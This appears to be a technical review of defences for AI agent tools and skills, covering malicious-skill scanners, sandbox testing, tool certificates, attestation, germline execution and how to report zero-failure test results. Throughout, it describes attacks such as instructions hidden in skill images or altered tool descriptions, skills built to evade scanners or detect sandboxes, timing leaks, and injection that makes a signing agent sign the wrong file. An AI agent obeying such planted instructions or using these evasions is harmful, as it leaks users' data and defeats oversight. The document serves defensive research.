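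The most common cause of false alarms was access to passwords, keys or local settings, which accounted for 36 per cent of the findings that Yang and colleagues analysed. In one case, a scanner blocked a telephone-booking skill because it sent an access key to the service that had issued the key. A certificate about declared destinations could avoid this mistake if the skill's author had declared the service and the scanner checked the manifest.

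Language models also make verdicts unstable. Yang and colleagues ran four scanners three times each with Qwen3.6. F1 scores hardly changed, but on one collection of marketplace skills, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64 per cent of the skills, SkillSpector on 57 per cent, skill-vetter on 33 per cent and Cisco's scanner on 16 per cent. An attacker could therefore resubmit a rejected package unchanged, and it might pass. An issuer can prevent this by storing the hash of every package it rejects.

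### The same scanner on different samples

Other groups tested two of these scanners on different skills. The tests in *SkillSentry* used three published benchmarks and their existing labels. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned 134,934 marketplace skills, and two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills. The team then compared scanners on 65 malicious and 13 harmless skills from those 359.

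| Sample | SkillSpector: recall / false positive rate | Cisco: recall / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seven collections (Yang and colleagues) | 68.7–94.2% / 7.0–22.2% | 88.1–95.1% / 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillTrustBench (*SkillSentry*) | 91.2% / 45.2% | 97.0% / 53.7% |
| MalSkillBench (*SkillSentry*) | 53.3% / 20.9% | 96.2% / 38.8% |
| HarmfulSkillBench, no harmless skills (*SkillSentry*) | 10.0% / – | 5.0% / – |
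| Reviewed marketplace skills (Etteib and colleagues) | 20.0% / 7.7% | 15.4% / 0% |

The first four rows are for scanners with a language model. Etteib and colleagues describe both products as keyword scanners, so they may have run the scanners without a language model, which would explain part of the drop. But that can't explain why the recall of Cisco's scanner fell from 97 to 5 per cent between two benchmarks in the same study. Readers can learn very little from a recall figure without a description of the sample.

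The choice of sample can also favour the researchers' own tool. Etteib and colleagues built a scanner that picks out the passages that get the most attention from a small model and has a larger model judge only those. It caught 95.4 per cent of the 65 malicious skills in a reviewed sample, but that sample contained only skills already flagged by this scanner or by the same larger model reading the whole skill. In a laboratory test without that advantage, it caught 52.4 per cent of 21 malicious skills. It also flagged 7 of the 13 harmless skills in the reviewed sample.

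Their review also shows that labelling is hard. The two reviewers confirmed 131 of the 359 flagged skills as malicious and 27 as false alarms, and classed 80 as tools for security testing. The other 121 remained in dispute. Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83 per cent, excluding the disputed skills and the testing tools. If all the disputed skills were harmless, precision would be 47 per cent, still excluding the testing tools.

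### Why scanners disagree

OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, runs three kinds of scanner on its skills. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, compared the scanners' results for 67,453 skill versions as of 31 May 2026. VirusTotal, which pools the verdicts of about seventy antivirus and reputation services, flagged 7.75 per cent. A static analyser, which searches code and text for dangerous patterns, flagged 6.57 per cent. The third scanner, SkillSpector, flagged 48.71 per cent.

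The three scanners flagged 35,600 skills between them, but 81.9 per cent of these received a flag from only one scanner. All three flagged 468, or 0.69 per cent of all the skills. The static analyser flagged only 6.57 per cent of the skills, so the three could not have agreed to flag more than that. If each scanner had flagged skills independently of the others, all three would have flagged about 170 of the same skills. The scanners therefore agree more often than they would by chance, but not by much.

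VirusTotal and SkillSpector disagree mainly because they check for different things. VirusTotal checks a skill's files for known malware. SkillSpector checks what the instructions let an agent do and whether the author has disclosed it. One skill on ClawHub uses the user's own login token to copy their meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the marketplace's final verdict was "clean". Both results can be right, since the skill handles sensitive data and its author openly discloses this.

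Koc and colleagues can't calculate recall, because their labels are the marketplace's own automated verdicts, which a language model produced after seeing the scanners' results. They do report that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a "malicious" verdict. SkillSpector flagged all 14 of the skills for which it has a result. The other 192 have no SkillSpector result, so its low count isn't evidence that it misses malware.

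An issuer that uses all three scanners has to decide how to combine their results. Refusing a certificate to any skill flagged by at least one scanner would have excluded 52.8 per cent of the skills on ClawHub, while refusing only those flagged by all three would have excluded 0.69 per cent. Neither rule is sensible, so someone has to check the reason for each flag.

Adding more scanners doesn't help if none of them examines the part that contains the attack. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) describes 36 compromised skills built from 28 clean ones. The malicious instructions are in the pictures that teach the agent a task. The labels are reliable here because the researchers planted the attacks themselves. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, agents carried out the planted instruction in 43.1 per cent of test runs. Five scanners in their default settings each flagged between 2.8 and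 11.1 per cent of the compromised skills.

Even 11.1 per cent overstates what the scanners detected. Each one flagged exactly as many clean originals as compromised skills: one, two, three, three and four, or between 3.6 and 14.3 per cent of the originals. The researchers compared the alerts by hand and found that most concerned content already in the clean version. These scanners mainly read text and code, so the lack of an alert was no evidence that the images were safe. An issuer that relies on such a scanner should list images as unexamined or refuse skills that contain them.

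### Reading the files and running the skill

All these scanners are static, meaning they inspect a skill without running it. A dynamic examination runs the skill in a sandbox and records what happens. SkillSentry does both. It first reads the skill's files for behaviour that goes beyond the stated purpose and sets up a test environment in which that behaviour should occur. It then does paired runs with and without the skill.

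In its developers' own tests, SkillSentry caught 96.1 per cent of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench, with a false positive rate of 4.2 per cent, and 94.7 per cent of those in MalSkillBench, with a false positive rate of 2.3 per cent. Its average F1 on the two was 96.26 per cent. The improvement was mostly a reduction in false alarms. On MalSkillBench, one configuration of skill-vetter had a slightly higher F1 than SkillSentry, at 97.44 per cent.

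The developers also tested it on four sets of disguised malicious skills, where its average F1 was 92.95 per cent. They give 80.07 per cent for the "strongest baselines", but that figure averages the scores of the best rival on each set. The best single rival, Cisco's scanner with a language model, averaged 71.2 per cent.

On one of these sets, SkillSpector caught every malicious skill. But it also flagged 80 per cent of the harmless skills, or 93 per cent when it used a language model, so a user could learn almost nothing from its flags. SkillSentry caught 76 per cent of the malicious skills in that set with no false alarms.

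SkillSentry both reads tools and runs them, and neither step works nearly as well alone. When its developers tested it without running the tools, recall fell to 80 per cent on SkillTrustBench and 84 per cent on MalSkillBench. Without reading them, recall fell to 8 and 4 per cent, although there were no false alarms. Ordinary test tasks rarely meet the condition that triggers hidden behaviour, such as the invoice reader's five-hundredth invoice. An examiner who had found the invoice counter in the code could set it to 499, process two invoices and see the second server appear in the connection log.

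In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested another dynamic examination, SkillDetonate. It replaces sensitive data with markers and follows them through files, programs and the agent's text to see whether they reach an unapproved server. On a benchmark of 150 malicious and 50 harmless skills, each in its original form and two disguised ones, it caught 96.7 per cent of the malicious versions and flagged 2.0 per cent of the harmless ones. Without the markers it caught almost as many, but the false positive rate rose to 16.0 per cent. Many harmless skills read a sensitive file or open a connection, and the examiner has to follow the data to know whether a skill sent the file's contents over the connection.

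On 622 malicious skills from real marketplaces, SkillDetonate caught an average of 87.3 per cent across the same three forms. Ji and colleagues started with 703 skills but left out 81 whose attacks they couldn't reproduce in their sandbox. If those counted as misses, the rate would be about 77 per cent. Yang and colleagues found only 193 distinct skills in the same set of 703, so the average may depend heavily on a few attacks that occur in many copies. The marketplace test included no harmless skills, so it couldn't measure the false positive rate.

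Most of SkillDetonate's misses in that test happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. A clean run may therefore show only that one model didn't follow a malicious instruction on one occasion, and a customer's agent may use a model that is more likely to follow it. A certificate based on dynamic tests should name the model that ran the skill.

Dynamic examination is slower, but the delay is acceptable if the issuer runs it once per release. SkillDetonate took about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner without a language model. SkillSentry took about 119 seconds on a sample where the slowest alternative took 51.

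### Why recall falls when the attacker adapts

Most published recall figures are measured on malicious skills that were already identified or were written as examples. Skills from real marketplaces enter these collections because a person or a scanner caught them, so the collections omit skills that nobody detected. Developers can also tune their rules to a published collection until the rules catch the skills in it.

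Recall can fall on a new collection of skills even if no attacker is reacting to the scanner. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter missed 7 per cent of the malicious skills in the main sample of Yang and colleagues. On SkillSafetyBench, which they had not used before, the same scanner and model missed about 109 of 154, or 71 per cent. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter missed about 52 of the 154.

An adaptive attacker with a copy of a fixed-rule scanner can submit only a version of a malicious tool that the scanner passes. The issuer's copy will then pass it too, so the scanner's recall against this attacker is zero, even if it caught 95 per cent of a benchmark. The evasion game is about this kind of attacker, which a benchmark of old samples doesn't include.

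Ji and colleagues report that malicious skills adapted to evade detection could get past every existing scanner they tested. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports the same result for the scanners it tested.

The dynamic examinations held up much better on disguised skills, but this test was easier for them because the disguises were meant to fool scanners that read files, and left the harmful behaviour intact for a sandbox to observe. An attacker who knows that the issuer runs the skill would try to hide the behaviour instead. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a skill might detect a sandbox and behave harmlessly there, and that no dynamic test is guaranteed to observe everything. The results of 96.7 and 92.95 per cent are therefore good evidence that dynamic examinations catch skills disguised from a static scanner, but weak evidence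 that they would catch skills designed to evade SkillDetonate or SkillSentry.

### Vendors' replies and later fixes

NVIDIA's response to the high number of SkillSpector flags appears in *ClawHub Security Signals*, which four of its employees wrote with two people from the OpenClaw Foundation. They describe the flags as advice about risk, not accusations or sufficient grounds for blocking a skill. This is a fair objection to reading the 48.71 per cent as a false positive rate, but it doesn't address the results of Yang and colleagues, who counted a skill as blocked only if SkillSpector recommended against installing it. By that stricter measure, SkillSpector still wrongly blocked between 7.0 and 22.2 per cent of harmless skills. It also advised against installing 45.8 per cent of the 84,560 ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues had its reports.

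Trail of Bits wrote and submitted changes to Cisco's scanner that add a strict mode, which rejects files the scanner can't read, and extend its full analysis to two more programming languages. Trail of Bits says the changes don't affect one of its test skills, because that skill contains only permitted files and relies on a plausible explanation to mislead the language model. A static scanner can therefore still be led to dismiss code it had correctly flagged as suspicious.

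Rejecting unreadable files can also cause false alarms. The version of Cisco's scanner that Yang and colleagues tested already treats incomplete analysis as a serious finding. That cautious rule contributed to the false alarms, since a file the scanner can't read is usually harmless. This is less of a problem for an issuer than for a marketplace, because an issuer can refuse to certify what it can't examine without calling the tool malicious.

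Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found, then tested the new version on new skills. With GPT-5.4, false alarms on one set of 150 harmless skills fell from about 66 to 9, and misses among 150 malicious ones fell from about 11 to 6. So at least some of the false alarms came from poor instructions and were easy to remove. The rewrite helped less with misses on SkillSafetyBench, which fell from about 52 to 32 of 154 with GPT-5.4 but rose from about 109 to 114 with Qwen3.6.

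Trail of Bits concludes that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills, and recommends hand-picked collections, including one it maintains. Its evidence shows only that particular static scanners can fail. It built four skills to get past those scanners, which doesn't show how often they fail, and it didn't test SkillSentry or SkillDetonate.

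## Changes after the certificate is issued, and limits imposed while the tool runs

Even a perfect examination covers a tool only as it was at the time. The department may later run something different without anyone having forged a certificate or deceived the issuer. A host can guard against this by checking that the tool is still the one the issuer examined. The host can also run the tool under limits that apply no matter how the tool behaves.

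### How a certified tool can change

Suppose the invoice reader passed its examination, and the host compares the package's hash with the certificate every time it loads the tool. The tool's description can still change, because the host gets it from the running server, not from the package. The server might download the description from the author's website so that the author can correct mistakes without a new release. An attacker who takes over that website can put instructions to the agent in the description without changing the package's hash.

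A library that the package downloads during installation can also change, as in the earlier example. Acharya and Gupta add that an attacker may claim the name of a package that its maintainer has abandoned. An issuer can prevent such changes by requiring the package to include every library or list each library's exact hash.

A remote server is the hardest case, because its operator can change the code and the host has no package to hash.

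### The tool-integrity property

Acharya and Gupta define a property called tool integrity, which rules out some of these changes. Whenever the agent calls a tool t, at any step i of any session,

def_i(t) = def_approved(t).

Here def_i(t) is the tool's definition at that step, meaning its name, description and input schema, and def_approved(t) is the definition the user approved. The host can enforce this by hashing the definition at approval and again before each call, and refusing the call if the hashes differ.

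A host that relies on a certificate should compare the tool's current definition with the one the issuer examined, so the certificate has to contain a hash of the examined definition. Comparing the current definition with the one the user last approved is weaker. Acharya and Gupta describe servers that expand a tool's powers over many sessions in steps that each look minor. A user who approves every step can end up with a tool very different from the certified one.

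| Change after the examination | Package hash | Definition hash |
|---|---|---|
| A local server downloads a new description | Unchanged | Changed |
| The installer fetches a new version of a library | Unchanged | Usually unchanged |
| A remote operator rewrites the description | No package to hash | Changed |
| A remote operator rewrites the code | No package to hash | Unchanged |

Acharya and Gupta claim that tool integrity defends against tools that change after approval, including tools that change their behaviour. This claim is too broad, because the definition of tool integrity leaves out the code. They later acknowledge that an operator could keep the description and change what the server does. They also propose that the server sign a record of its version and a hash of its dependencies, but a malicious operator has the signing key and can sign the old hash while running new libraries.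 They haven't implemented the framework, so there are no test results to weigh against these objections.

### Certificates bound to an agent's tools

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes capability-bound certificates, which belong to an agent, cover its whole set of tools, and are tied to each tool's code where possible. In Zhou's example, an agent certified to generate code and run unit tests acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Ordinary credentials would remain valid because the agent's identity hasn't changed, but a capability-bound certificate stops working until someone authorises the new set of tools.

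For each tool, the certificate records an identifier, a version, a hash hᵢ and the permissions Pᵢ. The issuer puts these entries into a standard format and hashes the whole list:

H_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(idᵢ, versionᵢ, hᵢ, Pᵢ)})).

When the agent asks for a credential, such as a database password, the verifier hashes the agent's current tools the same way and denies access if the result differs from H_cert. Hashing a list of 100 tools took about 52 microseconds in Zhou's tests, so a host can do it often.

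The changes this check can detect depend on how hᵢ is computed. For an open-source tool, hᵢ is the hash of the source code, so changing a single line invalidates the certificate. For a closed-source tool, hᵢ is only the hash of a public descriptor, which contains the tool's name, version and request format. The verifier can't hash the code because it doesn't have it. The provider could supply a hash, but nobody else could check that it matched the running code. Zhou acknowledges that a provider can therefore change a closed-source tool without changing hᵢ.

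A source-code hash is also limited, because the same source can load different libraries, and confirming that a compiled program matches its source requires rebuilding it and comparing the two builds. A certificate should therefore state whether each hash covers source code, an installed package or only a descriptor. Readers cannot tell the three apart by looking, since each hash is a string of 64 hexadecimal digits.

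For closed tools, Zhou suggests replaying recorded requests and comparing the new answers with the old ones. This could catch an invoice reader that starts returning false bank accounts, but not one that returns the same answers as before and also sends a copy of each invoice to the attacker.

### Expiry and re-examination

The issuer has to examine the tool again whenever the package or the definition changes. If only the description has changed, the issuer can reuse its analysis of the code but still has to consider what an agent might do with that code when following the new instructions.

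A tool that hasn't changed also needs periodic re-examination, because researchers find new flaws and attackers get better equipment. An expiry date limits how long hosts rely on old evidence. The host should check the date both when a tool loads and while it is running, since many hosts keep a local server running for a whole session.

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than 100 microseconds. That time covers only the cryptography. SkillDetonate took 153 seconds to examine each skill, so 520 automatic examinations at that rate would need about 22 hours of computing a year, which is affordable. Having a person review 520 releases would cost far more.

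To reduce this work, Zhou proposes certificates that accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool, and short-lived certificates that renew automatically. A version range works poorly for a security certificate because it covers releases that nobody has examined. Automatic renewal is useful if the issuer repeats its tests before each renewal. If the issuer only signs a new date, users will mistake old evidence for recent evidence.

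Even if the issuer re-examines a remote service often, a malicious operator can change the code after one test and restore it before the next. Unannounced tests from addresses the operator can't recognise are better. Zhou's bound for replay tests applies here if the test requests are a random sample of the kind customers send. If n tests all pass, then with confidence 1 − α, at most a share 1 − α^(1/n) of requests would have failed. For 50 passes and 99 per cent confidence, that limit is about 9 per cent. The bound covers only the testing period and differences that show up in the answers.

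### What a certificate for a remote service can say

If the invoice reader ran on its author's machines, an issuer couldn't certify that it "sends data only to declared destinations". The issuer would see the tool's answers, but not the server's other connections. The author could show the issuer source code, but the issuer would have no evidence that the server was running it.

An accurate certificate could state that on 2 October the service at a given address returned a definition with a given hash and answered 200 test requests correctly. It should also state that the issuer did not verify which code was running or where the service sent the invoices. The department then has to decide whether it trusts the operator with everything the agent sends to the service.

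*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) grew out of a need to let an agent safely use Gmail, Calendar and Drive through servers that Google operates. Metere points out that MCP gives a host no way to specify which servers it may use, how sensitive a task it may use each one for, or which of a server's tools it may use. A host can enforce such limits without seeing the server's code, but they don't restrict what the operator does with data it has received.

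### Checking the remote program before each call

Remote attestation can give the host evidence of what a distant server is running. Hardware in the server measures the loaded software and signs the measurement, which a verifier compares with the expected one. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses remote attestation to check the program almost at the moment of the call.

They start from OAuth, the standard by which a user authorises one program to access a service. OAuth establishes that the agent may use a server, but not that the server is still running the program the user meant to trust. In their example, an agent has permission to update support ticket T-17. Before the request arrives, the provider rolls the server back to a vulnerable version, and the authorisation remains valid. Their system adds four steps:

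1. The host specifies the tool, the operation, the object and the parameters that this call may involve.
2. A verifier checks recent evidence of which program the provider is running.
3. A separate service issues a lease, a short-lived signed permission that combines the limits on the call with the identity of the program. The lease works only for the caller that requested it.
4. A gate on the provider's side checks the lease immediately before the tool runs. It refuses the call if the program is the wrong one, the evidence is too old or the request exceeds the limits.

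When the gate accepted only evidence at most 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every simulated attack that exploited the delay between the check and the call. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it blocked 60 per cent, and with five seconds it blocked none. A monthly or yearly certificate therefore can't block these attacks. The percentages depend on the delays in the simulation, so 50 milliseconds isn't a safe limit in general.

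In another test, the complete system blocked all 190 attacks and allowed every harmless call. Without the check on the program, it missed 30 attacks, and without the check on the age of the evidence, it missed 20. The results show that each check blocks attacks the rest of the system misses. But Ding and colleagues wrote the attacks and simulated the attestation in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system would work with real hardware.

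A certificate and an attestation could complement each other. The issuer would examine a server program and put its measurement in the certificate, and attestation would show that the provider was running that program. But in Ding and colleagues' system, the provider's own policy determines which programs are acceptable. To protect against a malicious provider, the expected measurement would have to come from the issuer. The provider also controls the gate, and the guarantee fails if requests can reach the tool by another route.

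The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, points out that attestation is also limited by its assumption that an attacker is remote or has administrator access, but does not physically possess the machine. An attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from two widely used kinds of fully patched system, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A malicious author who runs a tool on their own hardware has this physical access, so attestation is more convincing when an independent data centre owns the machines.

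### Germline execution

Aun and colleagues instead have the host limit what data a tool's code can see, which requires no judgement about whether the tool is malicious. Hidden code can still run, but it can send a destination only data that the destination was already allowed to receive.

The signed text-recognition tool described earlier shows why ordinary restrictions aren't enough. Aun and colleagues ran it under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a system from Meta that limits the files and destinations a tool can reach. In its strongest configurations, MCPGuard blocked a direct connection to an unlisted server in every trial. But in all seven configurations, the tool leaked data from earlier calls inside its requests to the permitted service. Restarting the tool before every call would erase its memory of earlier calls. However, some tasks give a tool an invoice and a salary sheet in the same call, and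 it could still copy one into a request about the other.

Germline execution deals with both problems as follows:

1. When the user installs a release, the host verifies its signature and starts a clean process called the germline. This process loads the tool's code but never receives user data.
2. For each call, the host groups the declared destinations and the recipients of the result by the data each may see. The organisation using the tool sets these permissions.
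3. The host makes a fresh copy of the germline for each group and gives it only that group's data. The copies run one at a time, those with the least data first.
4. A trusted program called the broker handles all network requests. It delivers a request only if it comes from the copy assigned to that destination.
5. The host destroys each copy when it has finished.

Suppose the agent asks the tool to annotate an invoice with help from a salary sheet. The agent may receive both finance data and staff records, but the text-recognition service may receive only finance data. The host makes two copies of the tool. The first contains only the invoice, and the broker delivers its request to the service. The second contains both documents and prepares the result for the agent. If the second copy also tries to send the service a request, the broker compares that request with the first copy's instead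 of delivering it. If the requests match, the second copy gets the recorded reply to the first. If they differ, it gets a placeholder, and the broker records the difference as possible evidence of a leak.

The host creates copies for all declared destinations, whether or not the tool contacts them. Otherwise, a malicious tool could reveal one bit per call by either contacting a destination or not. Aun and colleagues tested this with a 64-bit secret. A host that created copies only on contact leaked all 64 bits in 64 calls, while a host that created them for all declared destinations leaked none.

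#### The noninterference theorem

Aun and colleagues prove a property called sink noninterference, where a "sink" is a destination. For every signed release and every declared destination d,

requests delivered to d = F(m, X_d, σ_d, τ, R_d).

The function F depends on the release. Its inputs are the public details of the call (m), the data that d may see (X_d), stored data from earlier calls that d may see (σ_d), a clock value and random seed set by the host (τ), and permitted replies (R_d). The salary sheet isn't among the inputs for the text-recognition service, so if someone changed every salary and repeated the call with everything else the same, the service would receive exactly the same requests. The proof holds however clever or well hidden the tool's code is.

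It does rest on five assumptions:

- Copies can communicate only through the broker. Timing is outside the model.
- The germline contains no user data. The broker checks before each copy that the germline has no extra threads, unexpected open files or shared writable memory.
- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the data policy and the signature check work correctly.
- Everything outside the protected contents is public, including the tool's arguments and the names of the documents.
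- A reply from a destination may contain anything that destination was ever allowed to see, and the host labels it accordingly.

The fourth is easy to violate by accident. If the agent passes a document named "Dismissal of J. Smith", every copy receives that name, even the copies that don't receive the contents. The agent could also write a salary into an argument, and the theorem would protect neither the name nor the salary.

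#### Results

Aun and colleagues wrote 52 malicious releases for five MCP servers, with attacks that included dormant code, theft of files and one compromised dependency. Two of the releases work together and count as one case, so there were 51 cases, each run three times. They put a random marker in every protected document and searched for it in everything that reached destinations not allowed to receive that document. The hosts below are listed from weakest to strongest, and the second, third and fourth each add a restriction to the one before.

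| Host | Runs with a detected disclosure |
|---|---|
| Signature check only | 114 of 153 (74.5%) |
| Labels on each reply | 108 of 153 (70.6%) |
| Limits on files and destinations | 51 of 153 (33.3%) |
| New process for every call | 15 of 153 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution with one copy holding all the data | 9 of 153 (5.9%) |
| Germline execution | 0 of 153 |

The single-copy version is an ablation, a test with one part of the method removed. Its nine leaks show that separating the data by destination contributes to the protection. The release with the compromised dependency had a valid signature and leaked in all three runs even when the host limited files and destinations. It leaked nothing under germline execution, although nobody had examined the new dependency.

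The search for markers could decode several common encodings but would have missed a leak in an unfamiliar one. The theorem covers every encoding, so the runs serve mainly to check the prototype. Aun and colleagues also had a language model generate 91 more malicious variants and detected no leaks from them.

The overhead seems acceptable for many agents. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and 31 of the 33 calls in a harmless test session needed only one. In 780 calls to four existing MCP servers, the tools returned the same results as they did without protection, except for the current time. However, tools lose any information they keep in their own memory between calls, so they have to store it through the broker instead.

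### What germline execution leaves out

A tool can still leak information through the timing of its requests. Aun and colleagues measured one such channel at about 40 bits per second. Running the copies one after another reduced it to at most 0.61 bits per second. At that rate, a tool could still transmit a 256-bit key in about seven minutes.

The theorem also doesn't rule out harmful commands sent to a permitted destination. A tool with access to a database could send a command to delete every record, since the command needn't contain any secret. The invoice reader could return a false bank account. The department would need separate controls on actions and payments.

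The theorem also does not limit what a destination receives to the data a task requires. If the policy lets the text-recognition service see finance data, germline execution would still send it the thirty unpaid invoices in Microsoft's scenario. A narrower policy would help, but someone has to write it and label the data correctly.

Finally, the host can't copy a remote tool, so it can only assume that every reply contains the most sensitive data the tool was ever allowed to receive. In one test, this assumption prevented two leaks that ordinary labels missed, but it also blocked three public posts by a harmless tool, while ordinary labels blocked one. The host still can't control what the remote operator does with the data.

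### Recording a guarantee that depends on the host

Under germline execution, the invoice reader with the hidden counter couldn't send invoices to its second server, because the broker would refuse the undeclared connection. Even if the author had declared the server, it would receive invoice contents only if the department's policy allowed it. On an ordinary host, the same release would leak the invoices. A certificate that stated only "does not disclose invoices" would therefore be false, even if the issuer had tested the tool under germline execution and seen no leak.

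The certificate should state the guarantee conditionally. For the invoice reader, it could read: "If a host runs release 1.4.0 under the named version of germline execution, and the five listed assumptions hold, no declared destination receives information about the contents of documents that the user's policy hides from it, except through timing." The certificate should also identify the broker software by its hash, name who checked it, and list the excluded harms.

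A separate entry should record what the issuer learned about the tool itself, such as whether it works correctly under this kind of host and which destinations it needs. Otherwise, a reader could take the host's protection as evidence that the tool is honest, even though a malicious release would qualify for the same guarantee.

The condition should also be machine-readable, so that a host can check whether it meets the condition. A host that doesn't provide germline execution, or doesn't recognise the condition, must not count the guarantee when it decides whether to load the tool. If the host does provide germline execution, it can keep the guarantee when the author releases an update, because the theorem covers every signed release. The issuer would still have to examine the update for false results and harmful commands.

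## Reporting test results as numbers

Aun and colleagues detected no disclosure in 153 runs under germline execution. The true rate could still be above zero, because a host that leaks in one run out of 200 would get through 153 runs without a leak almost half the time. An issuer that publishes such a result has to work out how high the failure rate could still be, and for which attacks.

### Zero failures in n trials

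Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When a test of n trials produces no failures, we can put a 95 per cent upper bound on the true failure rate. If the true rate were above this bound, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. The bound is approximately 3/n for large n, and about 1.9 per cent for n = 153. Getting it below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure, and getting it below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. A single failure in 153 trials would raise the bound from 1.9 to 3.1 per cent.

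Li, Wang and colleagues built PACE to check each tool call. Their small adaptive test of it had 30 cases, and in each one an attacker could revise the attack over up to 50 attempts. No attack succeeded against the check, so the upper bound is 9.5 per cent. Li, Wang and colleagues report 11.4 per cent because they use a two-sided Wilson interval. Both figures are legitimate, but a report should name its method. Otherwise, a reader comparing two tools may think one is more secure when only the statistical methods differ.

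They also ran the same attacks without the check, and 21 of the 30 succeeded. In nine of those 21 cases, the first success came from an attack that the search had generated, so a test with only the original attacks would have found 12. The other nine of the 30 cases never succeeded even without the check, so they are little evidence that the defence works. The bound rises to 13.3 per cent when the calculation includes only the 21 working attacks. This correction matters less for germline execution, where 114 of the 153 runs leaked on the weakest host, and zero failures in 114 gives a bound of 2.6 per cent.

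### Repeated runs of one attack

The formula assumes independent trials, but the 153 runs were 51 cases run three times each. If a flaw in the host lets a certain release leak, it will probably do so in all three runs. If the host blocks the release once, two more runs mostly confirm that it behaves consistently.

The results on the weaker hosts support this. The numbers of leaking runs were 114, 108, 51, 15 and 9, all divisible by three, as they would be if each case either always leaked or never did. It is therefore safer to count cases rather than runs (n = 51), which raises the upper bound from 1.9 to 5.7 per cent.

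Statisticians have a formula for intermediate cases. If an experiment has n runs in total, m runs of each attack, and a correlation ρ between runs of the same attack, the runs are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 153 runs are worth about 76, and the bound is 3.8 per cent. But a test without failures can't provide an estimate of ρ, because every run has the same result. Unless an issuer has other evidence, it should assume ρ = 1 and count attacks instead of runs.

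The right count also depends on what the reader wants to know. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes protections for an agent that signs documents with a private key stored in hardware. The protections are meant to stop hidden instructions in an e-mail or file from making the agent sign the wrong document. In the main test, none of 144 attacks succeeded. These were 12 scenarios, each run four times on each of three models, with the models' randomness set to zero.

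| What counts as a trial | n | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 144 | 2.1% |
| Each combination of scenario and model | 36 | 8.0% |
| Each scenario | 12 | 22.1% |

A reader who wants to know about a thirteenth scenario should use the last row, but even that row applies only if the new scenario resembles the first twelve.

In testing RuntimeTickets, Gao and colleagues counted a matched pair of test cases as one failure if an unauthorised message reached its recipient in any of the pair's attack runs. By this measure, attacks succeeded in 90.9 per cent of pairs without protection, 45.5 per cent with a list of permitted actions, and none with RuntimeTickets. This strict rule suits a security test because an attacker who can try several times needs only one success. Gao and colleagues fixed the rule before they saw any results, so they couldn't pick the count that looked best.

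### Attacks outside the sample

A confidence bound covers only attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. Sambrook and Sovio show how badly a bound can mislead when it is applied to other attacks. One of their protections is a filter, a language model that compares the user's request with the name of the file the agent is about to sign. In one experiment, they switched off the other protections. The user asked the agent to sign contract.txt, and the attacker tried to get it to sign a different file.

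When the attacker's file was called appendix_b.txt, the filter stopped the attack in all 60 trials, so by the formula its failure rate was at most 4.9 per cent. When the file was renamed contract_v2_final_approved.txt, the filter blocked no requests, and the attack succeeded in 44 of 60 trials, compared with 45 of 60 without the filter.

The 4.9 per cent bound fairly summarised how the filter handled the name appendix_b.txt. A thousand more trials with that name would have lowered the bound to about 0.3 per cent without revealing the weakness. Only a different attack could reveal it, and an attacker is free to use one.

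An average over several kinds of attack can hide a weakness in the same way. Among the 91 malicious variants a language model wrote for Aun and colleagues, 71 sent data to the attacker's own server and 20 sent it to a permitted destination. A defence that only restricts destinations would stop the 71 but none of the 20, an overall success rate of 78 per cent. That rate depends on the mix of attacks the model happened to write, and an attacker who knows about the defence will always use a permitted destination. An issuer should therefore report results separately for each kind of attack.

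### What belongs in the denominator

Metere reports two experiments on the check that compares changes with approved log entries. They give very different impressions of the check, mainly because they count different things.

The 27,000 simulated runs consisted of 5,400 with no fault and 5,400 with each of four planted faults. The faults were a change that nobody had approved, a log entry for a change that never happened, an approved change that silently failed, and an approved change that hit the wrong target. The check made no errors. If the 5,400 runs with a given fault were independent trials, the check's miss rate for that fault would be below 0.06 per cent.

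But Metere argues mathematically that the log and the observed changes can't match if one of these four faults has occurred, so the check detects them by definition. The experiment is good evidence that the program follows the definition for different numbers of files, agents and rounds. It provides no evidence about any other kind of fault, however many runs it includes.

In the other experiment, ten families of language models wrote 9,724 payloads for an agent to send through Discord and Telegram. Of these, 4,908 were legitimate and 4,816 were meant to be harmful. The open-source version of the software, which combines the check with a log and a scanner for confidential data, blocked none of the legitimate payloads and 76.3 per cent of the harmful ones. This recall figure is out of 4,816, so about 1,140 harmful payloads got through.

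Metere attributes these misses to the models that wrote the payloads. Some refused to write an attack, some produced broken data, and some wrote requests with harmless operations and targets. Counting only payloads with a recognisable fault gives a recall of 100 per cent.

Leaving out refusals and broken data is reasonable, since neither could have hurt anyone, but it is harder to justify leaving out requests with a harmless operation and target, because the check compares only those two things. A message that sends stolen data to an approved recipient, which the check is known to miss, would look harmless and could drop out of the denominator. The 100 per cent therefore shows little more than that the check catches faults in the operation or target.

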